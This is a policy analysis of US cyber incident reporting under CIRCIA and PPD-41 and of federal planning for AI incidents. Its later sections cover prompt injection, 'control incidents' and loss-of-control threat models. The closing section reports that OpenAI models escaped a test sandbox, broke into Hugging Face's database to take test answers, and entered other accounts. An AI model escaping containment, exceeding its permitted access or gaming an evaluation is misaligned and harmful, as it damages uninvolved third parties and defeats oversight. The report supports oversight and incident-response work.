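The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), which contains the text of CIRCIA, has no definition of a "substantial cyber incident". Congress instead set a minimum. To be reportable, an incident must involve at least one of these:

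- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or serious harm to the safety and resilience of the organisation's operations;
- a disruption of business or industrial operations, for example through ransomware, a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic that knocks a service offline) or a zero-day attack (one that uses a previously unknown flaw);
- unauthorised access or disruption through a compromised cloud provider, another outside company that runs systems or stores data, or the supply chain.

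CISA may set a higher threshold but not a lower one. Congress also told it to consider how sophisticated or novel the attacker's methods were, the type, volume and sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected, and the possible effects on industrial control systems.

None of these factors became a separate condition in the proposed rule. CISA decided against using novelty to narrow the definition, because it wants to know when old methods return as well as when new ones appear. It also chose not to limit reporting to critical systems, which spares companies from deciding in advance which of their systems are critical.

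The statute's definition of a cyber incident adds two more limits. The danger to systems or information must be actual, not just imminent, and it must arise "without lawful authority". The second condition also narrows the Secretary's power to declare a significant incident.

### The four tests in the proposed rule

Under the proposed rule, a cyber incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results. CISA gave examples of each.

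| Result | Incidents likely to qualify |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | A denial-of-service attack that shuts customers out for an extended period; encryption of a core business system; a large theft of data |
| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations | A noticeably higher risk of a hazardous chemical release; disruption of a system that keeps the power grid reliable; blocked or false 911 calls |
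| Disruption of the ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods or services | Ransomware that locks a company out of its industrial controls; a long shutdown after an attacker exploits a flaw |
| Unauthorised access through a cloud provider, managed service provider, other data host or the supply chain | Entry through a tampered software update, even with no sign of stolen data; entry with passwords taken from a managed service provider, a company that runs other organisations' systems |

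CISA set no numerical thresholds for "substantial" or "serious". A company has to consider how long the problem lasted, what it affected and how much data was involved. A few minutes of downtime on a public website would not normally count, but it might if the company sells webmail through that site. Brief access by an intruder could also count if it reached a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in to a network.

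The third test has no such adjective, so read literally it would cover every disruption. CISA interprets it as requiring some degree of seriousness because it is part of the definition of a "substantial" incident. A minor disruption to a critical system might therefore qualify while a larger disruption to an unimportant one would not.

The fourth test has no minimum, so any unauthorised access through a supplier counts, however little it harms the reporting company. CISA reasons that such a compromise can cause national damage even when most individual victims suffer very little. Congress had in mind examples such as SolarWinds and the attack on Kaseya, a managed service provider. If an intruder got the same access through a flaw in software the company had written itself, the company would have to report the incident only if it met one of the other three tests.

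CISA also listed incidents that would probably not qualify:

- a brief outage of a public website that provides no critical service;
- a short interruption to a business system, or a temporary need to reroute network traffic;
- the theft of one user's password when a second login check stops the thief from using it;
- malicious software that an antivirus program isolates before it can run;
- an attack through a known, unpatched flaw that the company detects and stops before the intruder does much more.

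In the last three cases the company's defences worked. CISA would therefore receive few compulsory reports of failed attacks, although such attacks can also show what an adversary is trying to do. CISA encourages companies to report them voluntarily.

### The exclusions, and the gap they leave for accidents

The proposed rule excludes three kinds of event. Two come from the statute. CISA added the third, which is lawful government activity, such as a police search of a company's servers under a warrant.

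An incident is also exempt if somebody caused it in good faith while doing what the system's owner had asked. This exemption applies, for example, when a contractor misconfigures a device and causes an outage, or when a security tester accidentally crashes a network. The request does not have to come from the victim. If a cloud provider commissions a test of its own systems and the test takes its customers offline, neither the provider nor the customers have to report it.

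The third exclusion covers a threat to disrupt a system as a means of extortion, if the disruption never happens. A company that pays the extortionist must still report the payment.

A company that shuts down its own systems to contain an attack cannot use the good-faith exclusion. The shutdown would not have happened without the attack, so the incident remains reportable. Under this rule, Colonial would have had to report in 2021, even though it closed the pipeline itself.

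PPD-41 covers accidents, but CIRCIA would do little to bring them to the government's attention. CrowdStrike's customers would probably not have had to report the failures caused by its faulty update of July 2024, because the update was authorised. When the cause of an incident is unknown, a company must report it if it reasonably believes that somebody may have acted without authority. But CrowdStrike found the fault well before any 72-hour deadline, so the cause was known by the time a report would have been due. The maintenance-related outages of November 2026 would probably be exempt for the same reason.

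### Who would have to report

The duty applies to a *covered entity*, which must belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, explain that an organisation in one of those sectors could qualify either by exceeding the Small Business Administration's size limits for a small business or by meeting a criterion specific to its sector, whatever its size. An AI developer would have to qualify in the same way.

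Congress told CISA to base the definition on the consequences of disrupting an organisation, the likelihood of an attack on it, and the chance that damage to it would help to disrupt critical infrastructure. Size is easy to check but only loosely related to these factors. The sector criteria help to cover small companies that matter, such as one that supplies a county's only treatment plant, but they don't exclude large companies that would be easy to do without.

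The organisation that suffers the impact has to report, and it is not always the one the attackers broke into. In CISA's example, a small hospital would have to report if it could not operate because ransomware had hit the company that supplies its medical records software. The supplier would have to report only if it was a covered entity and had suffered a substantial incident, although enough disruption to its customers could count as a substantial disruption of its own business. In the invented attack on a supplier of medication software to 200 hospitals, CISA might receive dozens of reports from hospitals before it received one from the supplier, and it might never receive one from the supplier.

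Federal agencies that already report to CISA under the federal information security statute are exempt. So are certain organisations that run the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

CISA estimated that 316,244 entities would be affected and would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, an average of less than one each. If reporting had begun in 2026, roughly as the original timetable implied, that would have meant about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. The number of incidents would be lower, because the total includes updates and reports of ransom payments.

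CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, with industry bearing $1.4 billion, or about $4,400 per entity, and the government $1.2 billion. Industry's largest expense would be becoming familiar with the rule, followed by preserving data and then reporting. The government's share is about twelve times what Congress appropriated for the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund.

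### When the clocks start

A covered entity must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The 72 hours do not start when the intruder gets in, which may be months earlier, or when an employee first notices something odd. CISA accepts that a company may need a limited time for preliminary analysis before it can form that belief. The U.S. Code bars CISA from setting a shorter deadline.

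A company that pays a ransom must report the payment to CISA within 24 hours, even if the attack was not substantial, for example because the company paid to avoid any disruption. If it pays within the first 72 hours of a substantial incident, it can report the incident and the payment together.

Suppose a gas company's engineers notice strange logins at 9 a.m. on Monday. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday they have good reason to think that intruders have encrypted the billing system, so the company must report the incident by 3 p.m. on Friday. If it pays a ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday, and it may cover the incident in the same report.

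The first report should describe the affected systems, the effect on operations, the weaknesses the attackers used and anything the company knows about who they were. The company does not need complete answers, but it must send updates promptly when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve relevant data, which could help investigators avoid the gaps in evidence they faced after SolarWinds.

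### How CISA could enforce the rule

If CISA's director has reason to believe, perhaps from a news story, that a company has failed to report an incident, the director can ask it for information. If the company gives no answer or an inadequate one within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena but cannot delegate that power. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue. A court can then punish continued refusal as contempt.

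CIRCIA's enforcement section contains no fine for reporting late. Congress relied partly on incentives instead. Government bodies may not regulate a company on the basis of information they obtained solely from its report or its answers to the CISA director's first request. But if the director has to issue a subpoena, CISA may pass what it learns to regulators or prosecutors, which gives the company a good reason to answer before then.

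This system has two weaknesses. CISA can ask about an incident only if it already suspects one, so a company that successfully hides one faces little risk. The enforcement powers also do not apply to state and local governments. Cities own many US water systems, so CISA could not subpoena some of the operators whose incidents matter most to public health.

### From substantial reports to a significant incident

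A company can decide whether an incident is substantial by looking at its own systems, operations and suppliers. Officials deciding whether an incident is significant must consider likely harm to the country or its people, often by combining evidence from many victims. An incident may therefore meet one definition without meeting the other.

| Case | Report required under the proposed rule? | Significant under PPD-41? |
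|---|---|---|
| Ransomware closes a large food company's offices for a week | Yes, if it is a covered entity | Probably not |
| Spies enter 300 covered companies through a tampered update, with no known theft | Yes, from each company | Probably, as a group of related incidents |
| A faulty but authorised update grounds flights nationwide | No, once the cause is certain | Possibly, if officials find demonstrable economic harm |
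| Researchers find a dangerous flaw in common software that nobody has exploited | No | Possibly, if officials treat the flaw as a cyber incident and expect harm |
| Intruders read a federal department's email | Not under CIRCIA, because the department reports under other rules | Depends on the harm, but automatic for a "major incident" |

The case of the 300 companies best shows how the two definitions are meant to work together. Each company sees one unauthorised login and no damage, and has no reason to think the country is in danger, but CISA receives 300 reports involving the same software product. After SolarWinds, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that "the more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern".

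The statute requires CISA to look for such patterns. CISA must immediately check each report for a connection to a continuing threat, and warn others who might be at risk without identifying the victim. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, it must share the information with the appropriate sector agencies and other federal agencies. If the reports came from power and water companies, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency could then request a Cyber UCG.

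These deadlines may be too slow for a fast-moving attack. If a company takes its full 72 hours to report and CISA takes a full day to share the report, other agencies could remain uninformed for up to four days after the company first reasonably believed an incident had occurred. When the SolarWinds breach came to light, agencies formed a Cyber UCG within days. CIRCIA is therefore likely to be more useful for revealing an unnoticed campaign than for alerting officials to a blackout, which they would learn of anyway.

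CISA also needs reports it can compare. In November 2026 it released a new form for the reports it already receives, Mascellino reported. The form describes attackers' behaviour using terms from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, which should help analysts connect incidents that look separate. CISA did not say whether companies would use the form under CIRCIA.

Even with a clear pattern, someone would still have to judge the likely harm to decide whether an incident was significant. Three hundred similar intrusions would reveal a campaign, but not whether the intruders meant to steal secrets or cut off the power. CIRCIA also does not require CISA to refer a suspicious cluster of incidents to the Cyber Response Group.

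CIRCIA requires CISA to review a reportable incident if it, or a group of incidents that includes it, also meets the law's definition of "significant". CISA must examine the details and publicise ways to prevent a repeat. Unlike the review in PPD-41's annex, this review doesn't require agencies to have formed a Cyber UCG, but the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that harm is likely. The statute sets no deadline for that decision.

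Congress would also learn more about cyber incidents than it does now. CISA must publish findings from the reports every quarter, without identifying victims, and brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends they show. The first briefing is due within 60 days after the final rule takes effect.

### Too many reports, too many companies

Many businesses objected to the proposed rule. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, from the law firm Wiley, summarised the main complaints, which were that the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, do little to reduce duplication with other rules and collect sensitive information from victims.

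In its 2024 proposal, CISA had already answered the complaint about volume. It agreed that extra reports would become less useful at some point, but thought technology and better procedures could handle large numbers. It was more worried about receiving too few reports to find trends or give early warnings.

This answer is fair for storage and sorting, since a computer can easily handle 72 reports a day. Deciding which reports point to something dangerous is harder and takes experienced analysts. CISA made its estimate before the second Trump administration cut cyberdefence offices. It may also receive more reports than it needs, because companies that are unsure have an obvious reason to report, and CISA encourages them to report or to call and ask.

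The objection about breadth is stronger. A covered entity may have to report an incident even if the affected systems have nothing to do with critical infrastructure. Many speakers at CISA's June 2026 town halls wanted the agency to drop the size criterion, according to Fein and colleagues, who advise companies on such rules at the law firm Covington & Burling. CISA made no commitment but repeatedly asked for specific wording and objective criteria, both for the list of covered entities and for the definition of a substantial incident.

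Removing the size criterion would reduce the burden, but CISA would then have to predict correctly which kinds of companies, small and large, matter in each sector. The fourth test also works best when many companies report, because a compromised supplier may have customers in every sector.

Duplication is also a problem. More than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in effect in 2024, and every state had its own data breach law. CIRCIA lets a company skip the report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another agency on a similar timetable. The exception applies only once CISA and that agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports. The proposed rule identified no existing requirement that would qualify. At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to relaxing the "substantially similar"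 standard. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has said only that "a lot of attention" went into the problem, Federal News Network reported.

Some speakers warned that a government database of companies' network designs and unrepaired weaknesses would be a valuable target for the same hackers the rule is meant to expose. CISA acknowledged the risk and invited suggestions for requesting less information. It was less flexible about how quickly companies must report, and pointed out that they could send a short first report and add details later. The two answers are compatible, because a shorter first report would reach CISA sooner and give hackers less to steal.

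### Delays, and the state of the rule in December 2026

CIRCIA required CISA to issue a final rule within 18 months of the proposed rule, or by October 2025. In August 2025 a government regulatory agenda moved the deadline to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025).

In February 2026, CISA announced town halls to hear from companies again and gather ideas on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). They were due to run from 9 March to 2 April, but CISA had to cancel them when DHS's funding lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). CISA held them in June, after missing the May date as well. In early July, the government set a new target of September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting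 rule by September*, 2026).

CISA missed that target too, though it finished its own work only slightly late. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October. The rule does not appear to have been published in the Federal Register by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, until 30 December.

Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the definition of a substantial incident has changed. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, which Wiley published on 6 October, noted that the draft final rule was not public and that the extent of CISA's changes was unclear. Fein and colleagues wrote in September that the requirements were unlikely to change much. They were making an informed guess from the statute and the town halls, and CISA's requests for clearer criteria suggest that at least some of the wording could be different.

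CISA can raise the threshold in the final rule, but the statutory minimum will still apply. Under the statute, the reporting duty begins on the date set in the rule, which may differ from the publication date.

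## Plans for AI incidents built on cyber response, 2024 to 2026

CISA held its first exercise for AI incidents in June 2024, ten weeks after it proposed the CIRCIA rule. Since then it has written guidance on such incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that houses CAISI. The planners took their definitions, stages of response and reliance on voluntary cooperation from cybersecurity. But most of what they reused covers how a single organisation handles its own incident. They made much less use of PPD-41's arrangements for coordinating federal agencies.

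### The exercises and CISA's playbook

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from companies and government spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through an invented attack without touching any real systems. CISA described this tabletop exercise as the federal government's first with companies on AI security incidents. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and Scale AI took part, along with several security companies.

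The government side closely resembled a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG). It included the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which lead the three tasks under PPD-41, as well as the NSA and the Defense and Justice departments. The Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute later became CAISI, was not on CISA's list of participants. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

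The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Sandy Reback of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it "the compromise of a critical AI system", so the AI was the target. Participants practised sharing information and working together, much as they might after an attack on any other important software.

The main practical lesson was whom to contact when an AI incident happens. CISA learned its contacts at the companies, and the companies learned theirs in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Lisa Monaco had presented PPD-41 eight years earlier as an answer to the same problem. The exercise also let participants discuss how attackers might use AI in future.

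In *Thoughts*, a blog post on the exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running it but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to solve. Lucas wanted to know what each party lacked, since a company is more likely to take part if it gets something it needs. This criticism also applies to much of cyber policy. An AI developer might want the government's intelligence on who is trying to steal its models, and CISA might want to know which power companies use a model with a newly discovered flaw.

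CISA held a second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, both exercises were meant to go beyond conventional cyber incidents. In January 2025 CISA published the finished version, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. In it, CISA asks AI developers, suppliers and users to voluntarily share information about attacks and vulnerabilities, such as how they detected the problem, which models and systems it affects and what they have done about it. The playbook also explains how CISA may use the information.

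The playbook covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The same test applies to other systems that the AI system enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these systems. The condition "without lawful authority", which PPD-41 lacks, would probably exclude a developer's own faulty update, even one that disabled an AI system hospitals relied on.

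### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, covers a wider range of dangers. A short passage headed "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" begins with the need to limit the effect on critical services when AI systems fail, whether or not anyone has attacked them. It proposes adding AI to the "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" of government and business.

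NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams would have standards, procedures and equipment suited to AI. The equipment included "fly-away kits", which responders pack in advance and take to a victim's premises. CISA was to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow for cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. The revisions would require an agency's chief information security officer to coordinate with its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the White House also wanted agencies to prioritize telling companies about AI vulnerabilities.

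The requirement to coordinate addresses the difficulty of telling whether an AI system has been attacked or is failing on its own. If a system that screens benefit claims starts rejecting valid ones, intruders may have tampered with it, or it may be working as built but handling new kinds of claims badly. A security chief can look for intruders, but the chief AI officer's staff are more likely to recognise the second problem.

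These tasks concern how responders work. The passage sets no threshold at which an AI incident requires several agencies to act together, and designates no lead agency. "Existing incident response doctrine" could be read to include PPD-41 and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, but the White House assigned no one to revise either for AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the passage because advance planning would help the government respond to an "AI emergency".

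### Two kinds of AI incident

Most of the visible follow-up came from NIST, which held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026 that drew more than 400 people from government, companies and universities. M S Raunak of NIST and Peter Cihon of CAISI opened it by proposing two categories of incident. In the first, "AI under attack", somebody compromises an AI system's security. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) takes its working definition of this category from CISA's playbook. Its examples include stealing a model, corrupting its training data, and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

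The second category, "AI-induced incidents", covers harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, other than through a breach of the system's own security. Examples include a criminal who gets a model's help in making a biological weapon and a foreign government that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI company. The malfunctions range from failures in critical infrastructure to chatbots that encourage users' delusions or self-harm.

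This category covers far more than emergencies, so Raunak and Cihon suggested that NIST might limit it to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. That would leave out some interests PPD-41 protects, such as the economy. An AI failure that froze card payments for a week might then not count unless it also endangered someone. The working definition also requires that the AI has already "caused harm", whereas officials can use PPD-41 when harm is only likely.

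The two NIST officials then asked the workshop whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether the resulting incidents were any different. NIST has published advice on incident response since 1991, and its current guide, revised in 2025, is for response teams in every kind of organisation. If a criminal uses AI to write a more convincing fraudulent email, the company that receives it still has to block the sender, change the stolen password and check what the thief opened, so its response team may need no new advice.

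Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, examined the roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim, a "deceiver", as in a fraudulent email, or a "force-multiplier" that carries out a whole hacking campaign for an attacker. Defenders can also use AI in the last two roles, for example to run a decoy system or detect intruders. Nelson, a NIST computer scientist, noted that the deceiver falls outside the definition NIST shares with CISA, and asked which real incidents would justify changing 800-61. This is a sensible test, because every response team needs time to learn new guidance.

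The case for new guidance is stronger for malfunctions than for attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before AI agents were in wide use. The analysis also relied on public media reports, which may undercount attacks because victims of theft have reason to keep quiet. Even so, guidance that covered only attacks would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

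Brennen also pointed out that people may need weeks to understand why a complicated AI system went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every organisation write a short-term containment plan before it starts using an AI system, so that staff know what to do during those weeks. A hospital that relies on a model to prioritise emergency patients, for instance, might plan to return to nurses' judgement at once if the model failed and keep a copy of it for investigators.

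Organisations should also decide in advance when to watch a misbehaving system and when to stop it. Investigators face the same choice with a human intruder. Watching an AI system for longer may reveal why it is misbehaving, but it may do more damage in the meantime.

NIST and CAISI planned one workstream for each category. The first would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI. The second would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, reported that after the workshop NIST added plans to explore new resources for model developers and to look at monitoring, evidence and information sharing. NIST also meant to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, the businesses that deploy models and the people who use them. When an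 AI agent causes harm, the developer may control the model, another company the agent's tools and a customer its instructions, whereas a hacked company usually at least knows that the damaged server is its own.

### A separate definition for agents that exceed their instructions

By then the government had begun to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's November bulletin used the new term for the May workshop, which suggests a change of vocabulary rather than scope.

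NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the material comes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk.

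The document defines an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a prompt injection causes an agent to leak files, the agencies would not treat the leak primarily as a control incident, because an attacker directed it.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being instructed to. But an agent that operates machinery, contacts strangers or spends money without permission may cause only a control incident.

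The three definitions now in use give different results. Here is how they would apply to some simple cases, read literally:

| Event | AI cybersecurity incident | AI-induced incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model | Yes | No | No |
| A prompt injection makes an agent leak its user's files | Yes | No | Not primarily, because an attacker directed the agent |
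| A criminal uses a model's advice to make and release a biological weapon | No | Yes | No |
| A model invents a reading at a power station, and the engineers damage a turbine | No | Yes | Probably not, because no agent exceeded its limits |
| An agent under test breaks into another company's server and deletes its data | Probably not, because the server is not part of the AI system | Yes | Yes |
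| An agent finds a way out of a test environment, but an engineer closes it first | No | No | Probably a near-miss |

The break-in fits CISA's playbook least well, because the playbook's definition centres on the AI system's own security, which may be intact. An ordinary cyber definition would cover it as an incident affecting the victim. The last case matters because the agencies also defined a *near-miss*, an occurrence that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. CIRCIA and NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident both exclude danger that is only imminent, but a developer following the October guidance would still prepare to detect and study such cases.

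Many of the practices would be familiar to a security engineer. Developers should give an agent access only to what it needs, run it on equipment they use only once, and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. But they should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A conventional test environment mostly has to keep outsiders away from the software inside it, whereas an agent may itself try to get out.

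The agencies also recommended that senior executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that developers write policies on when to shut down a model or test. They cautioned against relying only on other AI systems to monitor the agents, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, had told Congress that this was common practice because there was so much data.

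The guidance has no equivalent of the 0 to 5 schema. Each organisation is to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and the guidance lists severity scores as an area for future work. Two developers could therefore give the same escape different scores.

Notifying the government is the ninth practice, after coordinating with affected parties and before informing the public. All the practices are voluntary. The agencies also recommend that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report harm from an agent. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this approach leaves those outsiders dangerously exposed. The complaint is partly justified, because the guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents. A small company whose server an agent has broken into would have to look elsewhere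 for instructions. If it recognises the intrusion as a cyber incident, it can ask CISA for help and PPD-41's division of labour will apply, but it may not know at first that the intruder was an AI agent.

### Proposals from outside government

Outside researchers had begun to plan for AI emergencies before the Action Plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith, Katzke and colleagues, 2024) examines the federal government's ability to detect, prevent and respond to three kinds of threat: a powerful AI system becomes able to escape human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or users get round the safeguards of a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. The paper draws on counterterrorism and pandemic preparedness as well as cybersecurity, because experts in all three fields must prepare for threats whose form and timing they do not know.

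Only the theft is plainly a cyber incident from the start. The biological case might never involve a damaged computer, and its first sign could be a patient in a hospital. The loss-of-control case might or might not be a cyber incident, depending on what the system did after it escaped.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) concentrates on incidents in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system and the consequences may be catastrophic. It divides preparation into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation is the stage most like applying a threshold, because someone who notices a warning sign has to decide whether to alert people with more authority. At an AI company, that person may be an engineer who has never dealt with the government.

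In November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) treated incident response as one of three key capacities for managing AI risk. The other two were situational awareness (knowing what AI systems can do and how people use them) and the ability to change policy quickly.

The AI industry has been more concerned with separating different duties. At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguished information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, reporting is formal notice to an authority after an incident, and response is containing and repairing the damage. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends using existing institutions for response where they are strong. It also warns governments not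 to assume that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

That warning is sound, as the cyber system illustrates. Under CIRCIA, CISA could receive a report within 72 hours, but the report would not restart a pipeline. The Frontier Model Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and it does not want informal sharing to trigger a formal duty by accident. Its members would benefit from both, so its advice on deadlines deserves more caution. CIRCIA balances speed and thoroughness by accepting a short first report and requiring updates later.

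The most ambitious of these proposals came from Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies threats to critical infrastructure. Cilluffo had served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which proposed what became the 2021 declaration. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, September 2026) proposed an "AI Assurance Compact" between AI developers, the government and infrastructure operators.

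Its trigger would be an AI system whose capabilities "materially exceed demonstrated safeguards". Before going ahead with a high-consequence activity, the developer would have to present a credible safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence that the risk is under control. If the developer could not control the risk adequately, designated authorities could require it to limit or suspend the work until independent reviewers had seen better evidence. Developers would also have to report serious incidents quickly, preserve evidence and give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

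These powers go far beyond those of a Cyber UCG, which cannot order a company to do anything, and Congress would probably have to create them. PPD-41 requires officials to think that demonstrable harm is likely, so doubt tends to delay a response. Doubt would tend to delay the developer under the compact, because uncertainty would not automatically count as permission to proceed. Officials would also need a way to compare a capability with a safeguard, and the phrase "materially exceed" is little more help than "demonstrable" is in PPD-41.

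Cilluffo and Sellers did not say which body should lead. President Trump had called for an AI czar and an "AI Force" but had given few details. They thought that either of these, existing agencies or a combination could do the job, given clear objectives, authority and accountability. The confusion over who was in charge under the 2010 cyber response plan suggests that the choice matters more than they thought.

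Johnson also linked to a report on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks, a role similar to that of the former Cyber Safety Review Board.

### Three ways to build on what exists

PPD-41 hardly appears in this work. In their slides for the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon, Nelson, Brennen and the Frontier Model Forum all discussed incident response without mentioning the directive, Cyber UCGs or the severity schema. Their plans and the other proposals still imply three broad positions on who should convene the government.

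The first approach is to treat AI events as cyber incidents. CISA's playbook does this for attacks on AI systems, and NIST's first workstream would do the same by updating its cybersecurity guide. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for existing institutions is compatible with this approach, although the Forum did not say which institutions it meant. In an emergency, officials taking this approach could form a Cyber UCG under the present rules, with the usual lead agencies. CAISI might join through the Commerce Department.

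The second position is to build a parallel threshold and coordination group for AI. Cilluffo and Sellers come closest to it, because their trigger depends on what an AI system can do and they want authorities with power over its developer, but they do not insist on a new organisation. NIST, NSA and CISA have supplied one component by defining control incidents separately from cybersecurity incidents, and common severity scores could become another. The three agencies did not propose a coordination group.

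The third option is to rely on general disaster arrangements, such as the National Response Framework and the Stafford Act. None of these authors clearly argues for that. It would organise the response around the damage, so health agencies would lead in an epidemic and the Department of Energy in a blackout, whether or not AI had caused it. The Department of Energy's leading role after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown is a partial precedent. Cilluffo and Sellers share part of this focus on damage, because they want essential services to be able to keep running, or recover, after an operator has had to disconnect its AI.

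## AI agent breaches in 2026 and the federal response

In July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. The victim caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Two months earlier, officials from NIST and CAISI had asked a workshop whether AI incidents were different enough to need new guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed more cases, some of which involved government websites. The White House set up new programmes for AI security in 2026, but none is known to specify when agencies should act together and who leads, as PPD-41 does.

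### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work. The test ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models found a way out and inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then took the answers from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were only trying to do well on the test.

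*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the incident as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models carrying out an entire attack on an uninvolved third party on their own. The paper distinguishes it from a Chinese espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the work but people directed it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
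|---|---|
| About 9 July | The models try to leave OpenAI's test environment |
| 11 to 13 July | They attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 18 or 19 July | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also entered accounts on other services |
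| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI later added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that models had entered during other tests.

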